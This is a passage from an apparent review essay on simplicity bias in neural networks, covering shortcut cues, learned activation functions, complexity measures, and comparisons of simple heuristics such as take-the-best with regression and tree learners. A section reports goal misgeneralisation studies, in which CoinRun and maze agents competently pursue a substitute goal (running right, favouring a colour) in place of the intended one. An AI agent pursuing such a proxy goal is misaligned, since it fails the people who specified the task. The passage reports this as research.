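These results need not conflict with the finding that linear networks are unbiased, because the two papers mean different things by bias. Lim and colleagues' weights are those of the linear function that best fits the training distribution. Hermann and colleagues' experiments measure bias by comparing a network with the best classifier for its training environment, and by that standard a network with these weights might have no shortcut bias. It would still make many errors in an environment where the small clusters were common.

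For real networks, Lim and colleagues measure availability as the alignment between a set of labels and the kernel. On Waterbirds and on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, they found that shortcut labels had higher availability than the true labels for a pretrained ResNet-18. But they had chosen those shortcut labels by inspecting the network's test predictions. The result links the kernel to what the network learned, but does not show that researchers could have used the kernel to identify the shortcut in advance. A cleaner check used digits with a patch in the corner that indicated the label, and larger patches had higher availability.

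### CoinRun and goal misgeneralisation

Planted cues can also show what an agent has learned to pursue. In reinforcement learning, an agent acts in an environment, and training makes actions that lead to reward more likely. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a simple video game in which the character starts at the far left and must get past obstacles to reach a coin at the far right. Only the coin gives reward, but "get the coin" and "go right" lead to the same behaviour on every level.

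In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on this game and then tested them with the coin in random places. The agents still avoided obstacles competently but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralisation because the agent keeps its skills in the new environment but uses them for a different goal.

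The agent might also have behaved this way because it had learned to go to the wall at the end, so the team made the wall permeable. The agent ran straight through it in all 114 trials. But the predictions of the critic, the part of the system that learns to predict future reward, were highest just before the wall, and a visible coin made no noticeable difference to them. Two parts of the same system had therefore learned different cues from the same levels.

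Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels made agents much more likely to pursue it, and larger shares helped more. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the original failure and found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level later collected coins anywhere in the level. But small changes like these don't always work. In a maze where the goal was a piece of cheese, Langosco and colleagues varied the size of the corner region where the cheese could appear during training. The agents kept using location as a cue until the region was quite large.

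The failure is hard to measure because many coins lie on the way to the end of the level. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained an agent on 100,000 levels, and it collected 59.1% of randomly placed coins. A simple program that only moved and jumped to the right collected 55.5%. They attribute the difference to the trained agent's skill at avoiding obstacles, and they observed it jumping against the end wall with the coin behind it. Langosco and colleagues compared their agent with one that could not see the coin, and found that theirs missed the coin somewhat less often.

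*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) checks for the substitute goal by scoring agents on a reward for it that was not used in training. It concludes that agents with low true reward were mostly pursuing the substitute goal competently. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) trains agents whose policy is a readable decision tree. In a small grid world where the goal was always in one corner, the tree showed that the agent had not learned to look for the goal. Moving the goal in tests confirmed this, and using random positions in training corrected it.

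Chance can also affect which cue an agent adopts. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It usually chose the gem, which suggested a preference for colour over shape. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained more than 1,000 agents in a simplified version of the maze. They concluded that agents detect the goal through a particular colour channel, that the choice of channel is arbitrary, and that a different random seed can change the preference.

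Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 maze agents to seek objects of a given colour and shape. They trained most of the agents in two stages with different goals, then offered each agent 276 pairs of objects. Shape generally influenced the agents' choices more than colour in these mazes, and preferences from the first stage persisted after the second.

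If the two goals shared a feature, such as the colour red, agents learned to value the second goal's other feature much less than they otherwise would. This resembles an effect psychologists call blocking, in which an animal that already relies on one cue learns little about a second cue added alongside it. Brown and Young's model of these preferences draws on psychological theories of such learning.

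### From planted cues to natural data

Researchers who plant a cue can scramble it in the test data to learn whether a trained model's output depends on it. They can also change the cue in the training data, leaving everything else the same, to learn what made the model depend on it. The experiments with enlarged birds and randomly placed coins used this second method, and they are good evidence that a cue's availability and the mix of training cases affect which rule a model learns.

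These experiments are much weaker evidence about how often models rely on shortcuts in natural data, because the researchers chose cues that would compete. Most of the datasets also contain a cue that is sufficient on its own, so a network that has learned it has little error left to correct. Natural cues are usually only partly predictive, and the remaining error can lead a network to learn other cues. In the noisy slab experiment, however, the networks memorised the remaining cases instead.

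Correlated cues also make scrambling harder to interpret. Suppose a model takes a majority vote among three cues that always agree. Scrambling any one of them never changes the answer, because the other two outvote it, so a researcher who tested them one at a time would conclude that the model used none of them. Shah and colleagues avoided this error by scrambling all the complex features together, which they could do because they knew what the features were. Nobody has a complete list of the features in a photograph or a news story, and scrambling one of them may produce combinations that never otherwise occur. Paren, whose datasets consist entirely of planted parity features, acknowledges not having tested whether the findings apply to natural data.

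Some natural datasets resemble the planted ones. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (2026) audits a widely used collection of real and fake news in which no publisher has both true and false stories. A model can therefore do equally well by recognising the publisher's style or by judging the content. When style stopped being predictive, a pretrained transformer lost 2.5 times as much average precision (a measure of ranking quality) as a simple linear model. The transformer had used its greater capacity to recognise style more exactly. Analysing accuracy within the collection could not have revealed this, because the two rules give the same answers there. Telling them apart requires true and false stories from the same publisher.

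## Experiments that change the strength of the simplicity bias

In experiments with planted cues, researchers mostly change the data and observe how the network responds. Other researchers keep the data fixed and strengthen or weaken the network's bias toward simple functions. If a simple rule is good only when it fits its environment, the best strength for this bias should depend on the kind of data.

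### Learning the activation function

Changing the activation function, the nonlinear step that each unit applies to its summed input, can change the strength of the bias. The usual choice, ReLU, outputs zero for negative sums and leaves positive ones unchanged. Earlier work on random networks had identified it as a major source of the simplicity bias. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) used an algorithm to design a new activation function for each dataset. They defined each function by its values at about 50 points between −5 and 5 and joined the points with straight lines, so it could take almost any shape, including a wave or a sudden step.

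The algorithm has two loops. The inner loop trains a network's weights as usual, with the activation function fixed. The outer loop measures the network's error on examples the inner loop did not use, then adjusts the activation function to reduce that error. Each round starts from new random weights and a new split of the data, to keep the function from adapting to one particular network. Finally, the researchers freeze the function and train new networks with it, using the optimiser settings that worked best for ReLU.

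Nothing in this procedure rewards complexity. The team measured complexity afterwards, by how much a network's output rises and falls along a straight path from one training example to another. If *x*<sub>0</sub>, ..., *x*<sub>n</sub> are equally spaced points on the path, the total variation is

$$TV(f)\approx E_{x_0,x_n}\left[\sum_{k=0}^{n-1}\big|f(x_{k+1})-f(x_k)\big|\right]$$

where *E* is an average over pairs of examples. The team used 200 paths of 100 points each. They first subtracted the straight line between the two end values, so that a linear function scores zero. Suppose a path has five points. Outputs that climb steadily from 0 to 1 score 0, a single jump (0, 0, 1, 1, 1) scores 1.5, and outputs that jump up, down and up again (0, 1, 0, 1, 1) score 3.

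### Images and tables

On four standard image collections, the learned functions classified images about as well as ReLU, with slight gains on two of them. Starting the search from ReLU led to a smooth version of it that closely resembles the widely used GELU. Starting from zero led to wave-like functions that did equally well. Functions close to ReLU are therefore not the only ones that work well for image classification.

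The team then gave the networks the same images but asked for the answer in a different form. Instead of giving each class its own score, the network had to output the class number, which the team rounded to the nearest class. Accuracy fell, and the learned functions now had a clear advantage. These are the results for networks with four hidden layers:

| Image collection | ReLU | Function learned on that collection |
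|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 76.7% | 79.7% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 73.9% | 75.1% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 42.9% | 54.1% |
| CIFAR-10 (objects and animals) | 16.1% | 22.6% |

Accuracy rose with complexity in this task but not in ordinary classification of the same images, so the right strength of bias must depend on the function the network has to learn, not just on the type of input. Much of the difficulty probably comes from the arbitrary class numbers. In Fashion-MNIST, T-shirts are class 0 and shirts are class 6, so two similar pictures need very different outputs. This makes the task a poor guide to predicting real quantities such as prices or temperatures.

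Tables often contain such jumps naturally. Suppose a model predicts daily visits to a clinic that opens every day except Wednesday, and one column gives the day of the week as a number from 1 to 7. A learner that favours slow variation uses neighbouring values as evidence about each other, so with limited data it tends to predict too many visits on Wednesday and too few on the days around it. A decision tree, which applies yes/no tests to one column at a time, needs only two tests to isolate Wednesday. Photographs rarely pose this problem, because a small change to the pixels seldom changes what the picture shows.

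Teney and colleagues tested 16 real tabular datasets. Ordinary ReLU networks generally did worse than boosted decision trees, which combine many small trees, but learned activation functions closed the gap. The best version gave each column its own function before the network mixed the columns. On an electricity dataset, this produced sharp boundaries at right angles to the columns, as a decision tree does. The best level of complexity varied widely across datasets, and on some it was low enough for ReLU networks to do quite well.

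In a simpler comparison from the same study, the team replaced ReLU with tanh(α*x*), where the single number α controls how steep the function is. Tuning α for each dataset also removed most of the disadvantage relative to trees. This is better evidence that the strength of the bias matters, because a learned activation function can change many things besides complexity. However, tanh and ReLU differ in other ways too.

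### Shortcuts and arithmetic

To test shortcut learning, the team used collages of a digit and a photograph, like those of Shah and colleagues but with ten classes. A ReLU network used only the digit and scored no better than chance when only the photograph was informative. An activation function learned for the photographs made networks use the photographs more, while one learned for the digits had the opposite effect.

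The success was only partial, because even networks with the function designed for photographs came to rely mainly on the digits if training continued long enough. The outer loop also needed validation images in which only the photograph predicted the label. Someone who can supply such images already knows what the shortcut is and could add those images to the training set instead.

The largest gains came on 22 algorithmic tasks, such as adding two numbers modulo 27, where the total returns to 0 after 26. ReLU networks averaged 19.9% accuracy. Activation functions learned for a single task averaged 54.0% across all 22, and one learned on all the tasks averaged 61.5%. ReLU networks often show "grokking" on such problems, where they fit the training examples long before they can answer new ones. The learned functions nearly eliminated this delay, although some networks using them overfitted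 later.

The functions learned for modular addition look like sine waves, which suit a repeating pattern. Modular addition has high total variation but a very short description. The learned functions therefore bias the network toward a different kind of simplicity, and the simplicity bias is weaker only by measures such as total variation.

Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2026) applied a similar method to small transformers in *Can Transformers Really Do It All?* and again found large gains on algorithmic tasks. For example, training on four-digit addition was two to three times as fast. But functions learned for one task often performed worse on other tasks than the standard design did. The 2025 functions transferred better, perhaps because all 22 of the 2025 tasks combined two values, whereas the 2026 tasks ranged from matching parentheses to copying a sequence.

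The gains on text were much smaller. On TinyStories, most model sizes improved by less than one percentage point at predicting the next token, although two of the widest models gained more than two points. The gains were somewhat larger on computer code than on English. Teney and colleagues note that these differences may disappear with more data, so they are weak evidence about the large models of late 2026.

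### Image models with a stronger bias

Image tasks may need different strengths of bias, even though ReLU gives good results on images. In *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*, Chang, Wang and Sun (2025) adjusted the bias of CLIP, a family of models that OpenAI trained to match images with text. They made the activation function smoother in the convolutional versions and scaled the signals in the normalisation layers of the transformer version, then fine-tuned the models on particular tasks.

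A stronger bias generally helped on new images from a shifted source. With the smoother activation, a version of ResNet-50 fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 improved from 90.2% to 92.3% on CIFAR-10.1, a newly collected test set. But on iWildCam, a set of wildlife photographs from automatic cameras, the convolutional models needed only slight smoothing, and the transformer did best with a weaker bias than its original. Chang and colleagues suggest that these photographs contain fine details that a strong bias suppresses.

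Models with a weaker bias mostly did better against adversarial attacks, which make tiny changes to an image to fool a model. Under one standard attack, the accuracy of the ResNet-50 version fell from 41.2% to 26.6% as the team smoothed its activation function. Weakening the transformer's bias raised its accuracy under the same attack from 21.7% to 32.5%. A model can therefore do better with a stronger bias on one kind of changed image and a weaker bias on another, even when the original images and labels are the same.

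*Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations* makes the strength of the bias part of the training objective. Like total variation, its measure uses a network's outputs along paths between examples. It approximates each path with a sum of Chebyshev polynomials, a standard set of curves that fluctuate more as their degree *k* rises. If *c<sub>k</sub>* is the amount of the degree-*k* curve in the sum, the effective degree and its normalised version are

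$$ED=\sum_{k=0}^{K}k\,|c_k|,\qquad ED_{\mathrm{norm}}=\frac{\sum_k k\,|c_k|}{\sum_k |c_k|}$$

For example, amounts of 2, 1 and 0.5 for degrees 0, 1 and 2 give an effective degree of 2 and a normalised value of 0.57. Across 27 training configurations of a ResNet-18, effective degree correlated more strongly with the gap between training and test accuracy than the other measures in the comparison did.

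Penalising effective degree in the training loss favours simpler functions. This raised the accuracy of a small vision transformer on CIFAR-10 from 87.8% to 90.8%. Mixup, which blends images and their labels during training, reached only 88.8%, so blending alone does not seem to explain the gain. On ImageNet, a much larger collection, the penalty added 1.4 percentage points to a basic training recipe and 0.6 to a stronger one. It also improved a fine-tuned CLIP model by an average of 1.6 points on five shifted image collections. On three language tasks, the gains were no larger than roughly the variation between runs.

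On images that joined a digit to a photograph, networks relied on the digit as a shortcut just as heavily with the same penalty as without it. This is expected, because using the digit was already the simpler rule. For the same reason, better performance on shifted photographs is not evidence that a stronger simplicity bias protects against shortcuts in general.

### Noisy parity

In a parity task, the learner has to find which inputs determine whether the total is odd or even. If 9 of 18 inputs count, there are 48,620 possible sets. A guess with eight correct inputs and one wrong one matches the true answer exactly half the time, which is no better than chance. Gradient descent relies on small changes that bring the network closer to the answer, but here a nearly correct set is no more accurate than any other wrong set.

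Paren added noise by giving up to 40% of the examples the wrong parity label. The multilayer perceptrons coped with this noise less well than the transformers and often memorised the wrong labels. Without noise, the perceptrons reliably learned parities with up to 16 inputs from 8,000 examples, and with up to 22 inputs from 80,000.

Another dataset contained five parity features, each more predictive but less available than the last. With 8,000 examples, a small transformer reached about 78% on new cases, far above any perceptron, but the perceptrons did better with more data. Paren attributes this pattern to the transformer's stronger simplicity bias, which prevents memorisation but also makes complex features harder to learn. However, the models also differed in other ways. At the same width setting, the transformer had about 35 times as many parameters, and only the transformer used weight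 decay and dropout, which discourage memorisation.

*Trapped by simplicity* provides a cleaner test because it changes the bias within one architecture. It uses noise in the inputs, not the labels, so the best predictor is often simpler than the true rule. For example, a majority vote among four inputs that counts ties as "yes" gives "yes" for 11 of the 16 combinations, so with enough noise the best prediction is always "yes". For parity, however, the true rule remains the best predictor.

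The researchers built a function with a much less sensitive alternative that predicted the noisy data almost equally well. Ordinary transformers learned the alternative. When the researchers added a term to the training loss that rewarded sensitivity, transformers learned the true function, but only if the reward's strength was within a narrow range. In the four-input majority task with 32% noise, the simpler rule predicted the data much better than the true one, and transformers typically failed to learn the true rule at all the strengths tested. Weakening the simplicity bias can thus help a model learn the true rule when a simpler one fits about equally well, but it cannot easily do so when the simpler one fits much better.

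### Limits of a single complexity score

All these studies describe a bias partly by one number, which can hide important differences. On SVHN, Teney and colleagues found that networks with ReLU and those with learned activation functions reached different accuracies at the same total variation. They acknowledge that their search must have changed parts of the inductive bias that this measure does not capture. The tabular results suggest that the direction of the boundaries may be one of these parts. Two functions can jump equally often along random paths even if only one has jumps that line up with single columns.

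Chang and colleagues object that total variation also depends on the scale of the outputs. Multiplying every output by ten multiplies the score by ten, although the shape of the function stays the same. In their ResNet-50 models, a score based on total variation hardly changed as they smoothed the activation function. They propose instead dividing a model's sensitivity to coarse patterns by its sensitivity to fine detail, and this ratio rose from 1.59 to 2.42. But the ratio measures which parts of an image affect the output, and a function that responds only to coarse patterns could still change abruptly.

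Normalised effective degree solves the problem of scale, although it is still a single number. In a test on polynomials with known degrees, doubling the outputs nearly doubled the ordinary measure but left the normalised one almost unchanged. Results from a modular division task complicate the account of grokking. Effective degree rose while the network memorised the training examples, peaked near the transition and then fell, so the correct rule was simpler than the memorised answers. This is compatible with the results on activation functions if the correct rule is more complex than the smooth functions that ReLU favours but simpler than an irregular table of memorised answers.

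### Tuning on images

ReLU may suit image classification so well partly because of selection. Teney and colleagues point out that researchers arrived at today's designs by trial and error, largely by improving performance on vision tasks. On this view, the architecture's success on those tasks is weak evidence that simplicity suits data in general. The no-free-lunch theorem already implies that no bias can suit every possible task.

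The drop in accuracy when networks had to output class numbers fits this explanation, because researchers had tuned their designs on image classification, not that task. The transformer results fit it too, since the standard design came closest to the best design on ordinary language, which developers have used heavily to test it. But both patterns could also arise without tuning, if image classification and language happen to need smoother functions than the other tasks.

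Tabular data provide a partial check. ReLU did quite well on some of the 16 datasets, and Goldblum and colleagues found that even convolutional networks could predict labels from tables converted into images. Tuning on photographs would not produce these results unless some tables shared relevant structure with photographs. Selection may therefore explain why the designs match images so closely, while shared structure explains why they work at all on data that nobody used to develop them.

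## Comparisons of simple heuristics with flexible learners on natural datasets

Psychologists have compared simple rules with flexible learners on natural data since the 1990s, mainly to test the claims of ecological rationality. They treat each dataset as an environment and ask which method predicts best in it. Most of the datasets are small tables describing items such as cities, schools or houses. The usual task is to judge which of two items has the higher value of an unknown quantity, such as population or price.

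### Take-the-best and tallying

Take-the-best goes through the cues in order of validity, stops at the first one on which the two items differ, and picks the item that this cue favours. If no cue separates them, it guesses. Validity here is the share of correct answers among the pairs that the cue can separate:

$$v=\frac{R}{R+W}$$

*R* and *W* are the numbers of pairs that the cue gets right and wrong. A cue can have high validity and still be of little use. Berlin is the capital of Germany and its largest city, so being the capital is a cue with a validity of 1. But this cue separates only 82 of the 3,403 possible pairs of 83 German cities.

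Tallying counts the cues in favour of each item and picks the item with more, guessing if there is a tie. It ignores the cues' validity and uses only their direction, which is whether "yes" points to a higher or a lower value.

Suppose someone has to say which of two cities is larger, and has four cues in this (invented) order of validity:

| Cue | City A | City B | Favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-division football team | no | no | neither |
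| Trade-fair site | yes | no | A |
| University | no | yes | B |
| Intercity train line | no | yes | B |

Take-the-best skips the football-team cue, stops at the trade-fair cue and picks A, without checking the university or train cues. Tallying counts one cue for A and two for B, so it picks B.

### The first 20 environments

Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein tested both heuristics in 1999 on 20 datasets from fields such as biology, economics and sociology. They split each dataset in half, fitted every method to one half and tested it on pairs from the other. Katsikopoulos, Schooler and Hertwig (2010), in *The Robust Beauty of Ordinary Information*, report that they repeated this 1,000 times. Todd and Gigerenzer (2000) give the averages:

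| Method | Cues used | Accuracy on fitted data | Accuracy on held-out data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take-the-best | 2.4 | 75% | 71% |
| Tallying | 7.7 | 73% | 69% |
| Multiple regression | 7.7 | 77% | 68% |
| Minimalist (cues in random order) | 2.2 | 69% | 65% |

Multiple regression, which estimates a weight for each cue from the data, had the best fit but predicted worse than take-the-best and tallying. Psychologists call this a less-is-more effect, in which more information or computation lowers accuracy beyond some point, even if it takes no extra time, effort or money. Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009) recall in *Homo Heuristicus* that when they asked audiences to guess the result in advance, experienced decision theorists consistently expected take-the-best to do 5 to 10 points worse than regression.

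Another result from the same datasets makes the effect look smaller. Naive Bayes, the most accurate method on these yes/no cues, scored 73%. Like take-the-best, it ignores the overlap between cues, but it combines all of them.

The experimenters also turned numerical cues into yes/no cues by splitting them at the median, which throws information away. When they kept the original numbers, regression and take-the-best both scored 76%. Hogarth and Karelaia (2004), in *Ignoring information in binary choice with continuous variables*, point out that almost any two items differ on a numerical cue, so take-the-best then amounts to using the single best cue. It is still surprising that one cue matched a full regression, even though it did not outperform it.

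Critics also argued that take-the-best is less simple than it looks, because someone has to work out the order of the cues. For 83 cities and nine cues, this takes 30,627 comparisons. Katsikopoulos and colleagues answered by training the methods on only two to ten items from each of 19 datasets. With seven items, take-the-best on numerical cues was already 74% accurate. Its accuracy depended little on ordering the cues correctly and much more on getting their directions right. Two items gave the correct direction about 60% of the time, and ten items about 80%.

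### Nearest neighbours, decision trees and 63 datasets

Regression is a fairly weak benchmark, so later studies used more flexible methods. In 2003, Chater and colleagues compared take-the-best on the German cities dataset with a three-layer neural network, the decision-tree learner C4.5, and two methods that compare new cases with stored examples. Take-the-best matched or beat them all when the training set contained up to 40% of the cities, but lost with larger ones.

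Brighton later noticed that the test had included the training cities, which favours methods that memorise. Gigerenzer and Brighton report that when the methods were tested only on cities outside the training set, take-the-best beat every rival at every training size. The rivals in their graphs include C4.5, CART (another tree-building method) and a nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the answer of the most similar training example. They add that an analysis of 20 datasets usually found the same result.

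A larger comparison was less favourable to the heuristics. Şimşek and Buckmann (2015), in *Learning From Small Samples*, used 63 datasets with between 13 and 601 items each. After training on half of the items, the average held-out accuracies were:

| Method | Held-out accuracy |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 74.7% |
| CART | 74.6% |
| Take-the-best | 74.3% |
| Best single cue | 73.4% |
| Tallying | 72.5% |

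The flexible methods performed slightly better. A rule that used only one cue scored 1.3 points below logistic regression. But when training data were very scarce, tallying generally did best.

Şimşek and Buckmann also explain why heuristics need so little data. Suppose a cue is right in 80% of pairs, and a learner must learn its direction. After one training pair, the learner has the right direction with probability 0.8 and decides new pairs correctly 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). After three pairs, its accuracy rises to 74%, and the maximum is 80%. The learner needs fewer examples when the cue is more accurate.

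### Three structures that let a heuristic match a linear rule

A linear rule multiplies the difference between two items on each cue by a weight and adds up the results. If Δ*x<sub>i</sub>* is A's value on cue *i* minus B's, the rule picks A when

$$w_1\Delta x_1+w_2\Delta x_2+\dots+w_k\Delta x_k>0$$

Researchers have found three conditions under which a simpler method must make the same choice. For simplicity, we assume that all the weights are positive and that the cues are ordered from largest weight to smallest.

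The first condition is dominance. If A is at least as good as B on every cue and better on at least one, every term is zero or positive, so the rule picks A whatever the weights are. Tallying also picks A, as does take-the-best with the cues in any order.

Cumulative dominance is weaker and therefore more common. Let *S<sub>i</sub>* be the sum of the first *i* differences. The linear sum can be rewritten as

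$$(w_1-w_2)S_1+(w_2-w_3)S_2+\dots+w_kS_k$$

Because the weights decrease, none of the brackets is negative. A therefore wins if no running total is negative and at least one adds to the sum. For example, differences of +1, −1, 0 and +1 give running totals of 1, 0, 0 and 1. A is worse on the second cue, but its advantage on the more important first cue always makes up for that, so here we need to know only the order of the weights, not their sizes.

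The third condition is that the weights are noncompensatory, meaning that each one is larger than the sum of all later ones. The weights 8, 4, 2 and 1 qualify, because 8 > 4 + 2 + 1, 4 > 2 + 1 and 2 > 1. The weights 5, 4, 3 and 2 do not, because 5 < 4 + 3 + 2. With yes/no cues and noncompensatory weights, later cues can never outweigh the first cue that differs between the items, so take-the-best and the linear rule always agree if they order the cues in the same way.

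Neither invented city dominates the other, even cumulatively, so the linear rule's choice depends on its weights. With weights of 8, 4, 2 and 1, A's score minus B's is 4 − 2 − 1 = 1, so the rule picks A, as take-the-best does. With weights of 5, 4, 3 and 2, the difference is 4 − 3 − 2 = −1, so it picks B, as tallying does.

*Linear Decision Rule as Aspiration for Simple Decision Heuristics* (Şimşek, 2013) measured how often these conditions hold in 51 natural datasets with 12 to 601 items and 3 to 21 cues. The linear rule was a regression with a penalty on large weights, tested on new pairs. It was right 79% of the time on average with numerical cues and 74% with yes/no cues. The table gives averages across datasets, with the range in brackets.

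| Structure | Numerical cues | Yes/no cues |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs with dominance (including exact ties) | 25% (0–91%) | 51% (7–100%) |
| Pairs with cumulative dominance (including exact ties) | 58% (11–94%) | 87% (61–100%) |
| Pairs where the first differing cue gives the linear rule's choice | 83% (49–99%) | 93% (77–100%) |
| Fitted rules with noncompensatory weights | – | 17% (0–100%) |

Strictly noncompensatory weights were rare, appearing in fewer than 1% of the fitted rules in 32 of the 51 datasets. Yet the first differing cue nearly always gave the same answer as the whole rule, since later cues seldom overturned it even when they could have. This explains how take-the-best can do well in environments that don't meet its textbook condition of noncompensatory weights.

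Şimşek took the order and directions of the cues from the fitted linear rule. The figures therefore show that a heuristic could imitate that rule with little loss of accuracy, not that a heuristic that had to learn the cue order itself would find the right one.

### Ignoring the overlap between cues

A heuristic that imitates a linear rule can at best tie with it, and needs lower variance to beat it. Gigerenzer and Brighton isolate the effect of variance by comparing take-the-best with a "greedy" version that differs only in how it orders the cues. After choosing the first cue, the greedy version recalculates the validity of the remaining cues using only the pairs that the first cue could not separate, and it repeats this after each later choice. This accounts for overlap between cues, and the greedy version fits the training data better.

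On new German cities, the greedy version did worse than take-the-best and about as badly as the other flexible methods. Its later recalculations use fewer and fewer pairs, so they are less reliable. Şimşek and Buckmann found much the same in their 63 datasets. In 35 datasets, the simple ordering was better at some training sizes and never worse, and in 4 the reverse was true. Most of the rest showed no difference.

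A heuristic does not always beat its rivals, even in an environment it can represent perfectly. Gigerenzer and Brighton built an artificial environment with uncorrelated cues and a noncompensatory pattern, in which take-the-best has no bias. Take-the-best still lost to the greedy version because it had higher variance. It beat the greedy version in a second environment, where the cues acted like increasingly high thresholds on one scale.

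Hogarth and Karelaia worked out when a single numerical cue should beat an equally weighted average of several. Suppose three normally distributed cues have correlations of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.3 with the outcome. If the cues are uncorrelated with each other, their average has a correlation of 0.69 with the outcome and picks the item with the higher outcome in 74% of pairs, compared with 70% for the best cue alone. If each cue instead has a correlation of 0.5 with each of the others, the average's correlation with the outcome falls to 0.49 and its accuracy to 66%, while the best cue's accuracy stays at 70%. In the second case, the two weaker cues carry no information about the outcome beyond what the best cue provides, so including them in the average only adds noise.

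Noise in the outcome has a similar effect to a lack of data. Gigerenzer and Brighton cite a study of seven investment problems that compared 14 optimising models with splitting the money equally between funds. The models had ten years of stock data for estimating their parameters, but none consistently earned better returns than the equal split.

### Heuristics as extreme priors

These contests mostly pit a heuristic that ignores some information against a method that takes all of it at face value. Parpart, Jones and Love (2018), in *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors*, filled in the space between the two. They started from ridge regression, which chooses weights *w* to minimise

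$$\lVert y-Xw\rVert^2+\theta\lVert w\rVert^2$$

The first term is the error on the training data, and the second penalises large weights. With θ = 0, this is ordinary regression. In Bayesian terms, the penalty is a normal prior on the weights, centred on zero with variance η². A smaller η² means a stronger prior and a larger θ.

Parpart and colleagues then assumed that the learner already knows the direction of each cue, so that each weight can only be positive or only negative. As the prior gets stronger, it squeezes all the weights towards zero. Within such a narrow range the training data can hardly favour one value over another, so every weight keeps the average size that the prior gives it:

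$$E\left[\frac{w_i}{\eta}\,\Big|\,X,y\right]\to\pm\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}$$

The weights become tiny but equal. Only their ratios matter when comparing two items, so the decisions are exactly those of tallying.

Take-the-best needs a different prior. In the second model, the learner makes a separate prediction of the outcome for each cue, and the prior suppresses only the influence of the other cues on that prediction. With no prior, the model is ordinary regression. When the prior is infinitely strong, each prediction depends only on its own cue's validity, as if the cues did not overlap, and following the largest prediction is the same as take-the-best.

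On all 20 datasets from the 1999 contest, both models predicted new pairs best with a prior of intermediate strength. The paper reports that this was true of the first model at every training size.

To see why in a simpler case, suppose the true weights in an environment have a mean of 1 and a variance of 0.25. A learner can ignore the data and set every weight to 1, use the estimates from the data, or take the best mixture of the two. The table shows the expected squared error per weight for each option.

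| Method | Noisy estimates (error variance 1) | Precise estimates (error variance 0.05) |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Estimates from the data | 1.00 | 0.05 |
| Best mixture | 0.20 | 0.04 |

Equal weights easily beat the noisy estimates, which is a less-is-more effect. But the best mixture, which moves each weight a fifth of the way from 1 towards its estimate, beats both. Ignoring information can therefore be better than overusing it without being the best option, which is the main challenge that Parpart and colleagues pose to the less-is-more literature. They argue that heuristics succeed because they approximate a prior that suits the environment, not because discarding information is an advantage in itself.

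They also found that ordinary regression beat tallying when both were given the directions of the cues in advance. The less-is-more effect returned when the methods had to learn the directions from the data. This fits Katsikopoulos and colleagues' finding that directions matter most, and suggests that regression lost some of the earlier comparisons because it got the directions of cues wrong.

Softer versions of the heuristics also did better in other work. In *Simple Trees in Complex Forests*, Schulz, Speekenbrink and Meder (2016) had many versions of take-the-best, each with its own order of cues, vote on the German cities. The vote was consistently more accurate than the classic heuristic, which was more accurate than CART.

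### The case for heuristics after Parpart

Gigerenzer and Brighton wrote nine years before Parpart and colleagues, but their paper can be used to reply to them. They claim only that more information does harm beyond a certain point, not that less is always better. They also cite ridge regression in support of their view, since it gains accuracy by accepting some bias to reduce variance. On that reading, the Bayesian result refines the account of why heuristics work.

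A second reply is that a learner must know how strong the prior should be to find the best mixture, whereas tallying has no such setting. In the example with noisy estimates, a learner who moved each weight four-fifths of the way towards its estimate instead of one-fifth would have an error of 0.65, much worse than with equal weights. Parpart and colleagues' guarantee likewise applies to a correctly specified model.

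This reply has some force when there are only a few examples, but less when there are enough to set the strength of the penalty from the training data. Şimşek did this for a linear rule, using cross-validation. The penalty improved accuracy in most datasets, by about 1.2 points on average with numerical cues and 0.5 with yes/no cues. So down-weighting works in practice as well as in theory, though the average gain is small.

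The two sides may also be answering different questions. Parpart and colleagues set aside limits on computation, while Gigerenzer and Brighton want to describe what people and animals do. Parpart and colleagues accept that the brain may use heuristics because the intermediate models are too hard to compute, but they suggest that people might instead use an intermediate strategy that merely looks like a heuristic in experiments. Comparing the accuracy of the models cannot show which explanation is right.

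### From small tables to large networks

The comparisons broadly support Hertwig and colleagues' list of conditions that favour simple heuristics, which includes scarce data and overlapping cues. However, the studies are not independent, because Şimşek's 51 datasets include the original 20, and most of the 63 datasets in the later collection come from those two.

The largest of these datasets has 601 items, while CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images. More data lower the flexible learner's variance but not the heuristic's bias, so the flexible learner can overtake the heuristic as the training set grows. This happens even in small datasets. When Parpart and colleagues reanalysed a dataset of house prices, take-the-best beat regression with 20 training cases and lost with 100. In *Probabilistic Formulation of the Take The Best Heuristic* (Peltola, Jokinen and Kaski, 2019), a probabilistic version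 of take-the-best beat logistic regression on three small datasets, but on a larger dataset about cars, logistic regression won at all but the smallest training size.

Simple rules may still be useful to networks trained on large datasets. Wilson argues that such networks have a soft preference for simplicity, which puts them closer to Parpart's intermediate models than to ordinary regression. None of the comparisons described here included a large modern network, so they cannot show how strong that preference should be when data are plentiful.

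The people who compiled the tables had also done most of the work of finding cues. They had decided that having a football team or a university might help predict a city's size, and had recorded each in a column. A network that learns from photographs or text has to find its own cues, and the easiest ones to extract may not be the ones a person would have listed.

Finally, the contests did not test how well simple rules cope with change, because the test items always came from the same source as the training items. Todd and Gigerenzer argue that simple rules should cope well, because the most informative cues are likely to stay informative. That is plausible for trade fairs and city sizes, but it fails for the backgrounds in Waterbirds. When a cue stops working, tallying loses only one of its votes, but a rule that relies on that cue alone has no other cue to use.

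## Which heuristics emerge in networks trained across many tasks

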